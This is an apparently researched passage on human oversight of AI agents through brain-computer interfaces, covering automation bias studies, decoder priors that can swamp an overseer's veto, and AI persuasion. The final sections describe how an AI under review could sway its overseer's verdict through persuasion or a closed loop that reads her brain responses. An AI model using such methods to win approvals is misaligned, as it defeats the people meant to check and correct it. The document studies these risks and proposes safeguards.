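The study's second experiment had 316 participants. The last column of the table shows how often they gave the same answer as the AI when the AI's answer was wrong or second-best.

| When the recommendation appeared | Clocks | Time per puzzle | Flawed recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | No | 76 seconds | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 seconds | 59% |
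| After the person's own answer | No | 79 seconds | 36% |
| After the person's own answer | Yes | 55 seconds | 44% |

People who saw the recommendation immediately worked almost twice as fast with the clocks, but were much more likely to accept a flawed answer. Their overall accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%, because following the AI saved time and usually gave the right answer. A manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would have concluded that the clocks were worth using.

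In an earlier experiment in the same study, researchers switched the clocks on and off every five minutes for 159 people. Once participants had worked with a clock, they kept much the same speed and habits when it disappeared. If overseers behave the same way, someone who gets used to approving routine changes quickly may not slow down for an important one.

Other results are less clear. In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half the images. They found that wrong advice did not overturn more correct estimates under the limit, but the resulting errors were larger and the AI's number influenced the final answer more. They also note that earlier studies differ on whether time pressure makes people rely on machines more or less. Swaroop and colleagues report that, in research by Cao and colleagues, people who had already answered and then had little time to reconsider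 usually relied on the AI less.

People in a hurry may tend to stay with the first answer they see or come up with. That would explain why time pressure makes them rely more on the AI's answer when it comes first and more on their own when they answer first. But it doesn't explain why Swaroop's participants accepted flawed advice slightly more often under pressure even when they had answered first.

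The coding experiment had no time limits. Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Finding and repairing a defect takes time, so this doesn't prove that the others would have succeeded if they had stayed longer. The share of time spent not typing is more informative. It was 62% in successful reviews and 43% in unsuccessful ones. The successful participants may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases during that time, and faster typing would not have replaced either activity.

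### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can try to counter automation bias with "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI's answer, for example by making people commit to a judgment before seeing it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defenses against manipulative chatbots, cites evidence that in one-off decisions these methods have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's reasoning, which can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

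But forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such methods failed to reduce the AI's influence. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

Answering before seeing the AI's opinion can make decisions slightly worse when the AI is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult an AI either before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and physicians without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference could be chance, but the AI-first group's 8.9-point lead on final diagnoses and next steps is unlikely to be. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so the opinion that group saw first was mostly correct.

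This trial measured how much a strong adviser helped, but an overseer has to catch an adviser's mistakes. A fair test of oversight would look separately at cases where the AI was wrong, as Chanda and colleagues did.

Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer had influenced its analysis anyway. If the agent under review saw the programmer's first judgment before explaining itself, its explanation might adapt to that judgment in the same way. Software could avoid this by withholding her judgment until the agent has given its own account.

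Working alone first takes time, and the benefit can disappear when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people documents of varying reliability about a local controversy and asked them to write an essay giving a reasoned decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot only in the first third of the session, only in the last third, throughout, or not at all. The score was based partly on the number of valid arguments.

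| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did best if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did best if they began alone. The pairwise differences within the 30-minute group are not statistically significant, but the overall reversal is. People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it, even with plenty of time. An overseer who starts from an AI's summary might therefore remember less that she could use to check the next claim.

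The availability of AI can also discourage people from admitting they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI declined to answer 36% of difficult questions in one study and 44% in another, and people who could ask an AI declined much less often. In a further experiment with 812 people, AI advice nearly doubled their confidence. "I can't tell whether this is safe" is often the right verdict for an overseer, so a brain interface that offered only "approve" and "reject" would leave out an important answer.

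### Which pauses a faster interface would remove

A review contains several pauses, and a brain interface would affect each of them differently:

| Pause | Likely effect of a faster interface |
|---|---|
| Entering commands and verdicts | Removes most of it |
| Waiting for the AI to respond | Leaves it unchanged |
| Reading, testing and thinking | Leaves it in place but makes it easier to skip |
| Making a judgment before seeing the AI's | Shortens the recording of the judgment; software can still require it |
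| Waiting for a verdict to take effect | Leaves it to the designer |

Removing the first pause could reduce automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. On most screens, approving a change takes one click, while rejecting it means writing an explanation. If the programmer could explain her objection through an implant as easily as she could approve the change, she would have less reason to let a doubtful one through.

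This benefit depends on the interface reducing the effort of rejecting more than the effort of approving. An interface that reduced both to a single thought would remove the extra effort of rejecting, but also the few seconds in which a reviewer might change her mind about approving. Nobody has measured how many errors people catch in those seconds.

Waiting is not valuable in itself. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that people did not rate chatbot answers detectably higher after a longer wait. They judged the same answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when they appeared gradually, and long waits made them less likely to ask further questions. The ratings measure preference, so they cannot show whether people noticed more mistakes. But an overseer who stops asking questions because the answers take too long is probably worse at the job, and a faster exchange with the agent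 would help her keep asking.

Pauses seem to protect judgment when a person uses them to do some work, such as forming an opinion or running a test. Swaroop's participants under time pressure took 14 seconds longer per puzzle when they had to answer first. Clicking on an answer takes only a second or two, so a brain interface could save little of that time. But it could make the requirement to answer first less annoying, and so make employers less likely to drop it.

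### Three hundred outputs

Suppose an AI produces 300 outputs in a day and 15 of them are wrong. A slow reviewer checks 100, chosen at random, and catches 60% of the errors in them. A fast reviewer checks all 300 and catches 40%. These catch rates are assumptions, and which reviewer lets fewer errors through depends on what happens to the work that nobody reviews.

On average, the slow reviewer's 100 outputs contain 5 errors, of which she catches 3 and misses 2. The 200 outputs she doesn't review contain another 10. The fast reviewer checks all 300 outputs and catches 6 of the 15 errors. If the company releases unreviewed work, 12 errors get through with the slow reviewer and 9 with the fast one. If it holds unreviewed work back, only 2 get through with the slow reviewer, but still 9 with the fast one.

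The assumed rates look reasonable given the results of Swaroop and colleagues. People who saw the recommendation with the puzzle rejected 59% of flawed recommendations without a clock and 41% with one. But the clock made them only 1.85 times as fast, not three times. The table also shows what would happen if a reviewer sped up by the amounts in that experiment, or kept the slow pace and used the time saved on input for extra checking.

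| Reviewer | Outputs checked | Errors caught | Errors that escape if unreviewed work is released | Errors that escape if it is held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, catches 60% | 100 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Fast, catches 40% | 300 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Hurried, sees the AI's answer first, catches 41% | 185 | 3.8 | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Hurried, answers first, catches 56% | 138 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| Slow, uses saved time to check, catches 70% | 100 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

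The two hurried reviewers catch almost the same number of errors, but when the company holds back unreviewed work, the one who answers first lets through far fewer because she reviews less work and reviews it better. These rows are only illustrations, because they apply rates from a logic puzzle to a different kind of work, and rejecting a flawed recommendation is not quite the same as finding the right answer.

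If the company releases all work, including what hasn't been reviewed, the fast reviewer lets fewer errors through than the slow one as long as she catches more than 20% of errors. If it holds unreviewed work back, she would have to catch about 87% to let through as few errors as the slow reviewer. A company with a lot of low-risk work might sensibly choose speed, but one whose AI controls payments or medical records would have a strong reason to hold unreviewed work back.

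Holding work back also delays good outputs. In the example, 190 of them wait along with the 10 faulty ones. The slow reviewer could get through all 300 in three days, letting 6 errors through in total. The fast reviewer finishes two days sooner but lets through three more errors. Whether the time saved is worth the extra errors depends on how much harm an error does and whether anyone can undo it.

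The last row of the table shows the most favorable use of a brain interface, since the reviewer doesn't speed up at all. It probably overstates the benefit. Instant output would save one minute in the half-hour review described earlier, and one more minute of checking is unlikely to raise anyone's catch rate by 10 points. Even a larger saving would help only if the reviewer spent it on checking rather than on reviewing more changes.

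## AI that completes the user's signal

An overseer who reaches the right verdict still has to communicate it to the AI. Many brain interfaces now include an assistance layer, which is AI that completes, corrects or acts on a partly decoded signal. The language model in Harrell's implant is one example. This layer makes weak signals usable by favoring the expected message, but an overseer's most important message may be unexpected.

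### How a decoder combines evidence with expectation

A recording of brain activity usually fits several messages. Suppose a man with a speech implant tries to say a word after "thank," and the recording fits "you" and "chew" equally well. "You" is far more common after "thank," so the system's language model ranks it higher. The system prints "you," which is almost certainly the word he meant.

Bayes' rule, which earlier gave the share of false alarms among flagged outputs, describes how to combine the two kinds of information. When there are only two possible messages:

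odds of "reject" after the recording = odds of "reject" before the recording × strength of the neural evidence

The language model provides the odds, before the recording is considered, that the user means "reject" rather than "approve." The strength of the neural evidence is how many times more likely the recording would be if she meant "reject" than if she meant "approve."

Suppose the programmer has found that the billing code ignores refunds, and she attempts to say "reject":

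1. The language model puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favor of "approve," so the odds of "reject" start at 1/9.
2. The recording fits "reject" three times as well as "approve."
3. Multiplying gives 1/9 × 3 = 1/3. Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%.

The system therefore outputs "approve," although the signal from her brain favored "reject." If the neural evidence had favored "reject" by 30 to 1, the odds of "reject" would have been 30/9, a probability of 77%, and the system would have output her veto. The table shows the probability of "reject" for other combinations.

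| Odds of "approve" before the recording | Neural evidence 3 to 1 for "reject" | 9 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 75% | 90% | 97% |
| 9 to 1 | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 99 to 1 | 3% | 8% | 23% |

Evidence of about 3 to 1 is realistic for devices that read from the scalp. In the cursor-control experiment in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), the decoder picked the correct direction about 77% of the time, or odds of 3.3 to 1. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a system in which people vetoed a robot's planned path through their error-related potentials. Its decoder was right about 70% of the time, or 2.3 to 1 if it made both kinds of mistake equally often. Implants give much stronger evidence, but Harrell's word accuracy of over 99% includes the language model's help, so his neural signals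 alone would be weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

The language model improves overall accuracy. Suppose the programmer gives 1,000 verdicts, 900 approvals and 100 rejections, and the neural evidence favors the correct verdict by 3 to 1 in 75% of cases and the wrong one by 3 to 1 in the rest. Without the language model, the system gets 750 verdicts right, including 75 of the rejections. With it, the system outputs "approve" every time, because evidence of 3 to 1 cannot outweigh prior odds of 9 to 1 in favor of approval. It then gets all 900 approvals right and all 100 rejections wrong. A company that measured only accuracy would choose this version, even though the programmer cannot use it to reject anything.

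She could try again if she noticed the mistake. Two independent attempts would give combined evidence of 9 to 1 and raise the probability of "reject" to 50%, and a third would raise it to 75%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because whatever weakened the first signal, such as fatigue or a shifted electrode, would probably weaken the others too.

### When the assistance layer resembles the AI under review

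If the language model learned the 9 to 1 odds from the programmer's past verdicts, they describe her habits correctly but are not based on the code in front of her. A more capable assistance layer might also read the code and predict her verdict on it. Its predictions would be better on average, but they would depend on an AI's assessment of the code.

This would matter most if the assistance layer and the coding agent were similar models, or the same one. Both might miss the absent refunds, and the assistance layer might then put the odds of approval at 99 to 1. If her neural signals favored a veto by 3 to 1, the combined estimate would still give only a 3% probability that she meant to veto. If the assistance layer detected the fault, it would predict a rejection, and her veto would go through easily. Her vetoes would therefore be most likely to fail on the faults that only she had noticed.

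The calculation is a reasonable estimate of what she meant. But the company would record that she had approved the code and treat her approval as a human check on the AI, even when it came mostly from another AI.

### The UCLA copilots

AI can assist with movement as well as word choice. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested AI "copilots" that helped people move a cursor and a robotic arm. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the study had four participants, one of whom was paralyzed from the waist down. All four wore EEG caps.

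In the cursor task, participants had up to 24 seconds to reach each of eight targets and had to hold the cursor there for half a second. The participant with paralysis did almost four times as well with the copilot, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*.

In the arm task, a camera and image-recognition software located four blocks and four crosses on a table. The participant steered the arm, and the copilot picked up or put down a block whenever the arm came within about 2.5 centimeters of a suitable one. The supplement to the paper gives the number of attempts in which each participant moved a single block to its target:

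| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralyzed from the waist down | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| No motor impairment | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| No motor impairment | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| No motor impairment | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

These are large gains for a device that needs no surgery. With the copilot, the participant with paralysis also moved four blocks in a row, which took him about six and a half minutes. But the sample is tiny, and it includes only people whose signals the decoder could read. Two other people with paraplegia tried the system for a day but did not continue, because their attempted leg movements did not produce clear enough EEG signals.

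The copilot also made mistakes. In some of the paralyzed participant's early trials, it used a score based on the arm's distance and direction to predict which block he wanted. Once, it picked up the wrong block, which he could see immediately because it was in front of him.

The copilots suit tasks where the goal is easy to guess but hard to reach. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain explains that the challenge is to identify someone's goal, such as picking up a glass of water, because the movements that follow are fairly standard. Giving a verdict as an overseer is the opposite kind of task, since clicking "reject" takes almost no movement. A copilot could do little except guess the overseer's verdict, which she should decide for herself.

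### Whether users notice the help

If people could feel when an interface had changed their message, they could correct it. But experiments suggest that with brain interfaces, the sense of agency, or the feeling of controlling one's own actions, depends heavily on whether the result looks right.

Evans and colleagues had 15 healthy people move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping one hand. After each attempt, participants said whether they had felt in control. When the cursor followed the decoder without delay, they said yes about 84% of the time. When the computer secretly reversed the direction, this fell to between 20% and 34%.

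In another condition, the cursor moved at random, regardless of the participant's brain activity. People still reported control in 39% of these trials, though individuals varied widely. Their answers depended mainly on how often the cursor moved the way they had been told to move it. They tended to report control once it did so about two-thirds of the time, and decoder accuracy explained almost none of the remaining variation in their answers. A computer that corrected a user's poor control could therefore make the user feel more in control.

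An overseer would therefore have a good chance of noticing if "reject" came out as "approve," since the result would contradict what she wanted. She would be less likely to notice if the system had correctly guessed her verdict from hardly any signal. The guess would do no harm at the time, but it would lead her to think the channel worked. She might discover the problem only when she tried to send an unusual verdict.

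People with implants may have better information. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (2022), Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues tested a man with tetraplegia who had used an implant for two years. The device decoded which hand movement he was attempting and stimulated his forearm muscles to produce it. In some trials, the researchers made it produce the opposite movement, such as closing his hand when he tried to open it. The table shows how often he said he had been in control.

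| Feedback | Reported control |
|---|---|
| He saw the right movement on a virtual hand | 94% |
| He saw the opposite movement | 5% |
| He felt the right movement in his own hand | 98% |
| He felt the opposite movement | 9% |
| He felt the right movement but saw the opposite one | 69% |
| He saw the right movement but felt the opposite one | 52% |

He detected plain reversals very well but was much less consistent when his senses disagreed. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, a later analysis of the conflicting trials, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) found that a brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement predicted whether he would claim the movement as his own. So his feeling of control depended partly on the state of his brain before he saw or felt any result.

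Serino and colleagues also found that the device's action changed the signal. Before the hand moved, activity in the motor cortex reflected the movement the man intended. After he felt the movement, it reflected what his hand had done more than what he had intended. When the device made the wrong movement, the decoder even found more evidence for it.

This could undermine the obvious safeguard of reading the overseer's brain again after the system has shown her its interpretation. If the device signaled "approve" with a felt sensation, the second reading might partly reflect that sensation. The effect did not occur when the man only saw the movement, so words on a screen might be safer. This evidence comes from one highly practiced user, and the intention to move a hand is much simpler than a verdict on computer code.

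Users may also willingly give up control. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) had 30 healthy people work in pairs to serve themselves food and drink with robots in a simulated kitchen. At the lowest level of automation, users steered the robot by looking at the screen and chose its actions by EEG. At the middle level, they picked a destination and the robot found its own way there. At the highest level, they chose only what to eat and drink.

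Participants generally preferred full automation and found it much less work. They tended to feel more in control at the middle level of automation than at the highest, but this difference was not statistically significant. Preferring full automation is sensible for fetching pasta, but an overseer with the same preference would gradually hand over the decisions she is supposed to make.

### Bradford Smith and Grok

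Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. He uses the implant to move a cursor. In 2025 he invited people on X to ask him questions, and some readers asked about his answers because they were so polished. He told MIT Technology Review that he had used the chatbot Grok to turn his text into full answers: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

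His account is reasonable. Smith could read each draft before posting it, and many people send letters that someone else wrote for them. But he also described a case in which the idea itself came from the AI. *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* reports that a friend asked Smith for gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses. Smith chose a suggested reply that recommended a bouquet of carrots, and his computer read it out in a copy of his own voice. He found the idea creative and funny.

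Harrell, by contrast, attempts each word himself. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, written with Card, he describes reading to his daughter and helping her with problems at school. He can check the decoder's output against the words he attempted. When Smith picks a suggestion, he may have no earlier sentence to compare it with, and can then only ask himself whether he is happy to send it.

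That is enough for a joke about carrots, but a commentary published by CAFE points out that an AI inventing details would be far more serious when a patient was trying to express medical preferences. A similar concern applies to an overseer's written objection. If the programmer signals "reject" and a chatbot writes the reasons, the agent may try to fix a fault that she never found and leave the refunds unchanged.

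Smith has said he would like a more personal model, trained on his past writing, that answers with his opinions and style. Such a model might produce fewer sentences he would never have written. But an overseer's personal model would learn from her past judgments, so it would be least reliable when a new kind of fault had just changed her mind.

The case also involves a conflict of interest. Elon Musk controls Neuralink, X and the company that makes Grok, so one person had influence over the implant, the chatbot and the network where the replies appeared. There is no evidence that anyone used this influence to steer Smith's answers. But an overseer would have good reason to want different companies to supply the AI agent she reviews and the software that completes her sentences.

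### When suggestions change the writer's opinion

The AI might misreport the overseer's opinion, and its suggestions can also change that opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Afterwards, all participants answered a survey about their attitudes, and 500 independent judges rated the opinions in the posts.

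The assistant's opinion affected both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported in the survey afterward. The change in their writing could come from accepting convenient phrases they did not quite believe, but the change in their reported attitudes suggests that some of them had come to believe what they wrote.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how this might happen. The suggestions appear while the writer is still forming an idea, so they draw attention to particular views of the topic, which then feel natural to pursue. Writers also adapt the AI's text to their own tone, experiences and reasoning, which may make it harder to recognize that the viewpoint came from someone else. The study does not strictly establish cause and effect, and it too used a deliberately opinionated assistant. An assistant that only finished common phrases would probably have less influence.

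Suppose the programmer starts to write "This change" and the assistance layer offers "handles charges correctly and passes all tests." Both claims are true. But if she accepts the sentence and continues from there, she is writing about what the code does well, and may never get to refunds. Asking her to confirm her approval can reveal that a decoder has misread her, but it won't show that the suggestion changed her mind, because she will confirm honestly.

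No one knows whether the effect would be stronger through an implant. Someone who produces each word with effort has more reason to accept a suggestion than someone who types easily, and Harrell left about a quarter of his sentences only mostly correct. But an overseer who has tested the code has firmer grounds for her opinion of it than most people have for their opinions about social media. Designers could reduce the risk by turning off suggestions until she has recorded a verdict.

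### Assistance that drifts over time

Nagarajan uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for assistance that drifts toward quick acceptance and away from the user's lasting goals. It can happen because speed and low effort are easier to measure than whether the user said what she meant. The test is whether a change in the assistance improves the short-term measure and makes the lasting outcome worse. In symbols, for a change in assistance *a*:

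Δ*P*(*a*) > 0 while Δ*G*(*a*) < 0

Here *P* is the short-term measure and *G* is a lasting goal that the user or a clinician has specified in advance.

For example, the programmer might accept a suggested "approve" in half a second but take several seconds over any other suggestion. If the system learned from this to offer "approve" sooner and more often, her average response time would fall and she would report less effort. If she also failed to send some of the rejections she would have sent without help, this would be neuroadaptive overfitting.

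Nagarajan distinguishes this problem from two similar ones. If the system had offered "approve" too readily from the start and never changed, the problem would be over-assistance. If the assistance were sound and the programmer trusted it too much, the problem would be automation bias. The distinction matters because training the overseer to be more careful would not correct a system that kept learning the wrong thing.

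Nagarajan's proposed remedy is to adjust the pace of assistance. A supervisory program would consider the strength of the neural evidence, the uncertainty, the stakes, the user's fatigue and her goals, and then choose one of three modes:

| Mode | When to use it | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Clear intention and low stakes | Completes words or smooths movements |
| Guarded | Moderate uncertainty | Shows its confidence, ranks alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation |
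| Slow | High uncertainty or high stakes | Requires explicit confirmation, declines to act or returns control to the user |

In the veto example, the system could weigh the stakes as well as the probabilities. With a 25% chance that the programmer meant "reject," approving the code is the better choice only if a mistaken approval would do less than three times as much harm as a needless delay. A mistake in software that handles payments could easily do more harm than that. The system should then hold the code and ask her, even though "approve" is the more likely reading.

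It would be safer for the program to slow down whenever the neural evidence and the language model favor different answers, even if the combined result is nearly certain. When the language model puts the odds of approval at 99 to 1, the final probability of "approve" is 97%, even though the neural evidence favors "reject." A program that used only the final probability to measure uncertainty would choose the fast mode and miss the veto.

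The program that chooses the mode would also be assessing the work. If it used an AI to estimate the stakes, and that AI made the same mistake as the agent and classified a high-stakes change as routine, the overseer would review the change without the protection of the slow mode. An organization could avoid this by listing in advance the kinds of change that always require the slow mode.

The framework is a proposal with no trial data. Nobody has shown that neuroadaptive overfitting occurs in a brain interface, or that varying the pace would prevent it. Nagarajan suggests testing this by changing only the assistance while the decoded brain signals stay the same, then comparing speed with measures such as how often users correct the meaning or disown the result. Researchers could adapt the test for oversight by asking people to send vetoes at agreed times and counting how many arrive with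 the assistance on and off.

### Separate decoders and confirmation

The most direct way to protect a veto is to decode it without the language model. A system could use the model for ordinary writing but read verdicts with a separate decoder that gives "approve" and "reject" equal prior probability. Neural evidence favoring "reject" by 3 to 1 would then give it a probability of 75%. However, the decoder would also misread a quarter of the user's approvals as rejections.

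A second, independent reading helps with this if the system approves code only when both readings come out as "approve." The table compares this rule with a single reading, for a weak decoder that is right 75% of the time and a better one that is right 95% of the time.

| Method | Weak decoder: rejections lost | Weak decoder: approvals held up | Better decoder: rejections lost | Better decoder: approvals held up |
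|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, combined with odds of 9 to 1 for "approve" | 100% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| One reading alone | 25% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Two readings, which must both be "approve" | 6% | 44% | 0.25% | 10% |

With the weak decoder, the rule preserves most rejections but delays almost half of the approvals, which the overseer would have to repeat. With the better decoder, the rule works well as long as the same language model doesn't influence both readings.

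The rule deliberately makes rejecting easier than approving. This suits an emergency stop, where waiting for confirmation could do more harm than stopping by mistake. A factory might accept several needless stops a week to avoid one injury, though managers might disconnect the system if the stops became too common.

Confirming verdicts would take very little time. At 2 seconds each, confirming 300 verdicts a day would take 10 minutes, and 2 seconds after a half-hour review is negligible. Text would take longer to confirm. At Harrell's average speed, a 100-word objection takes about 107 seconds, and confirming each of ten sentences for 2 seconds would add another 20, or 19%. Confirmation also takes effort. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, note that acting through a brain interface is more mentally tiring than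 ordinary movement.

Frequent checking would also give the overseer a second AI to supervise. In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for making AI agents active partners in brain interfaces, but they acknowledge the objection that constant checking for invented content could turn users into "supervisors rather than beneficiaries." They reply that agents could show how confident they are, ask when a signal is ambiguous and learn from corrections. This should reduce the number of checks. But an agent that learns from corrections could also drift toward whatever the user accepts most easily.

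A confirmation is more reliable if it uses a different kind of signal from the original choice. In the kitchen experiment by Douglas and colleagues, the EEG decoder's first choice turned blue, and the user could cancel it by clenching their jaw, which a separate decoder detected from muscle activity. If the user cancelled, the robot carried out the other option. Switching automatically is convenient with only two dishes to choose from, but an overseer who cancels a mistaken "approve" may want more time rather than a rejection. Her cancel signal should therefore stop the process and let her choose the next step.

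Most overseers could give a still simpler signal by pressing a key. A key press needs no language model to interpret it, so the AI's predictions can't outweigh it. An overseer could dictate her reasons through an implant and still press a physical button to approve or reject. The button might be slightly slower, but that matters only in an emergency stop. A person who cannot press a key would need a decoder good enough to make a veto clear without a language model's help.

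## How an AI could change the overseer's judgment through the interface

The AI under review might influence which verdict the overseer reaches, whereas an assistance layer can misreport a verdict she has already reached. The AI could try to influence her with words alone, but if it could also read her brain activity, it could measure how well each attempt worked. If it could stimulate her brain, it might change her judgment without offering any argument.

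No experiment has tested whether an AI can sway an overseer through an implant. Researchers have measured the effect of words on tens of thousands of people, though mostly on their political opinions. The evidence on reading and stimulating the brain comes from simple laboratory tasks and from studies of monkeys and surgical patients.

### Persuasion through words alone

In one of the largest persuasion experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they told each model which side to argue and asked participants to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A typical conversation moved people about 9 points more than the control group moved.

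Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. But their claims were less accurate. With the instruction to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making many claims quickly.

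*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI was still more persuasive. Forty-three of the debaters then practiced against the AI and tried again, but were still less persuasive. Only when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed was it no longer more persuasive.

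| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

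These results count against using a faster interface to take in an agent's explanations. If the programmer could absorb the agent's account of its billing code five times faster, the agent could make five times as many claims in the same time, but each claim would take her as long to check as before. A company could instead limit the agent's reports to a few dozen words, though short reports might leave out evidence she needs. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it doesn't show whether limiting only one would be enough.

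Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for elections, but less so for oversight, because an overseer often gives her verdict minutes after reading the agent's report.

An AI could also obtain an approval without changing the overseer's opinion of the work. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and giving information about the issue was the least effective of the eight strategies tested. The extra signatures came mainly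 from people who already supported the cause. By analogy, an agent might most easily hurry an overseer who already leans toward approval. But people give up little by signing a petition, and a programmer whose job depends on the code has more reason to hesitate.

A programmer who tests a refund should be harder to mislead than someone discussing politics. But knowledge alone gave people limited protection in the debating study, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

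Warnings may help a little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning shown before a conversation with a persuasive AI, and in one study also told some participants about the AI's specific motives. An employer could easily give overseers both kinds of warning.

An agent may influence its overseer even if no one has told it to, because training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study by M. Cheng and colleagues in which flattering AI made users trust it more and take less responsibility for their part in a conflict.

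### Learning a bias from the AI

An overseer may find it harder to notice what she has learned from seeing hundreds of the AI's answers than to examine an argument it makes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed how this can happen with a simple task.

Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on these answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent, so favoring the more common answer improved its predictions.

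New participants judged each group themselves, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers were "sad" about 50% of the time before they used the AI, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials with it. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for that group, so they were not copying it. People who saw other humans' answers instead did not become more biased.

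Having the overseer answer before she sees the AI's answer can't remove what she has learned from its earlier ones. If an agent routinely treated refund tests as unnecessary, a programmer who had reviewed hundreds of its changes might stop thinking of refunds. A faster interface would expose her to more of its answers each day, which might speed up this learning.

Accurate AI had the opposite effect, so it could train people to be better overseers. In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, even though they again answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate.

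An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised participants' own estimates by about 2, a small change that they didn't recognize. They believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both. Both tasks required quick guesses without feedback on the correct answer, whereas an overseer who later hears from customers about missing refunds has a chance to correct herself.

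### Choosing what to show from the brain's response

With read access, an AI could use a closed loop, a system that measures a person's response and uses it to choose what to do to that person next:

1. The AI shows the overseer a sentence or picture.
2. The device records her brain's response.
3. Software estimates whether the response is closer to a target.
4. The AI uses the estimate to choose the next item.

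The loop can help or harm oversight, depending on what the agent is aiming for. An agent could try different explanations of the billing code until the programmer was no longer confused, or until she felt comfortable approving code she should reject.

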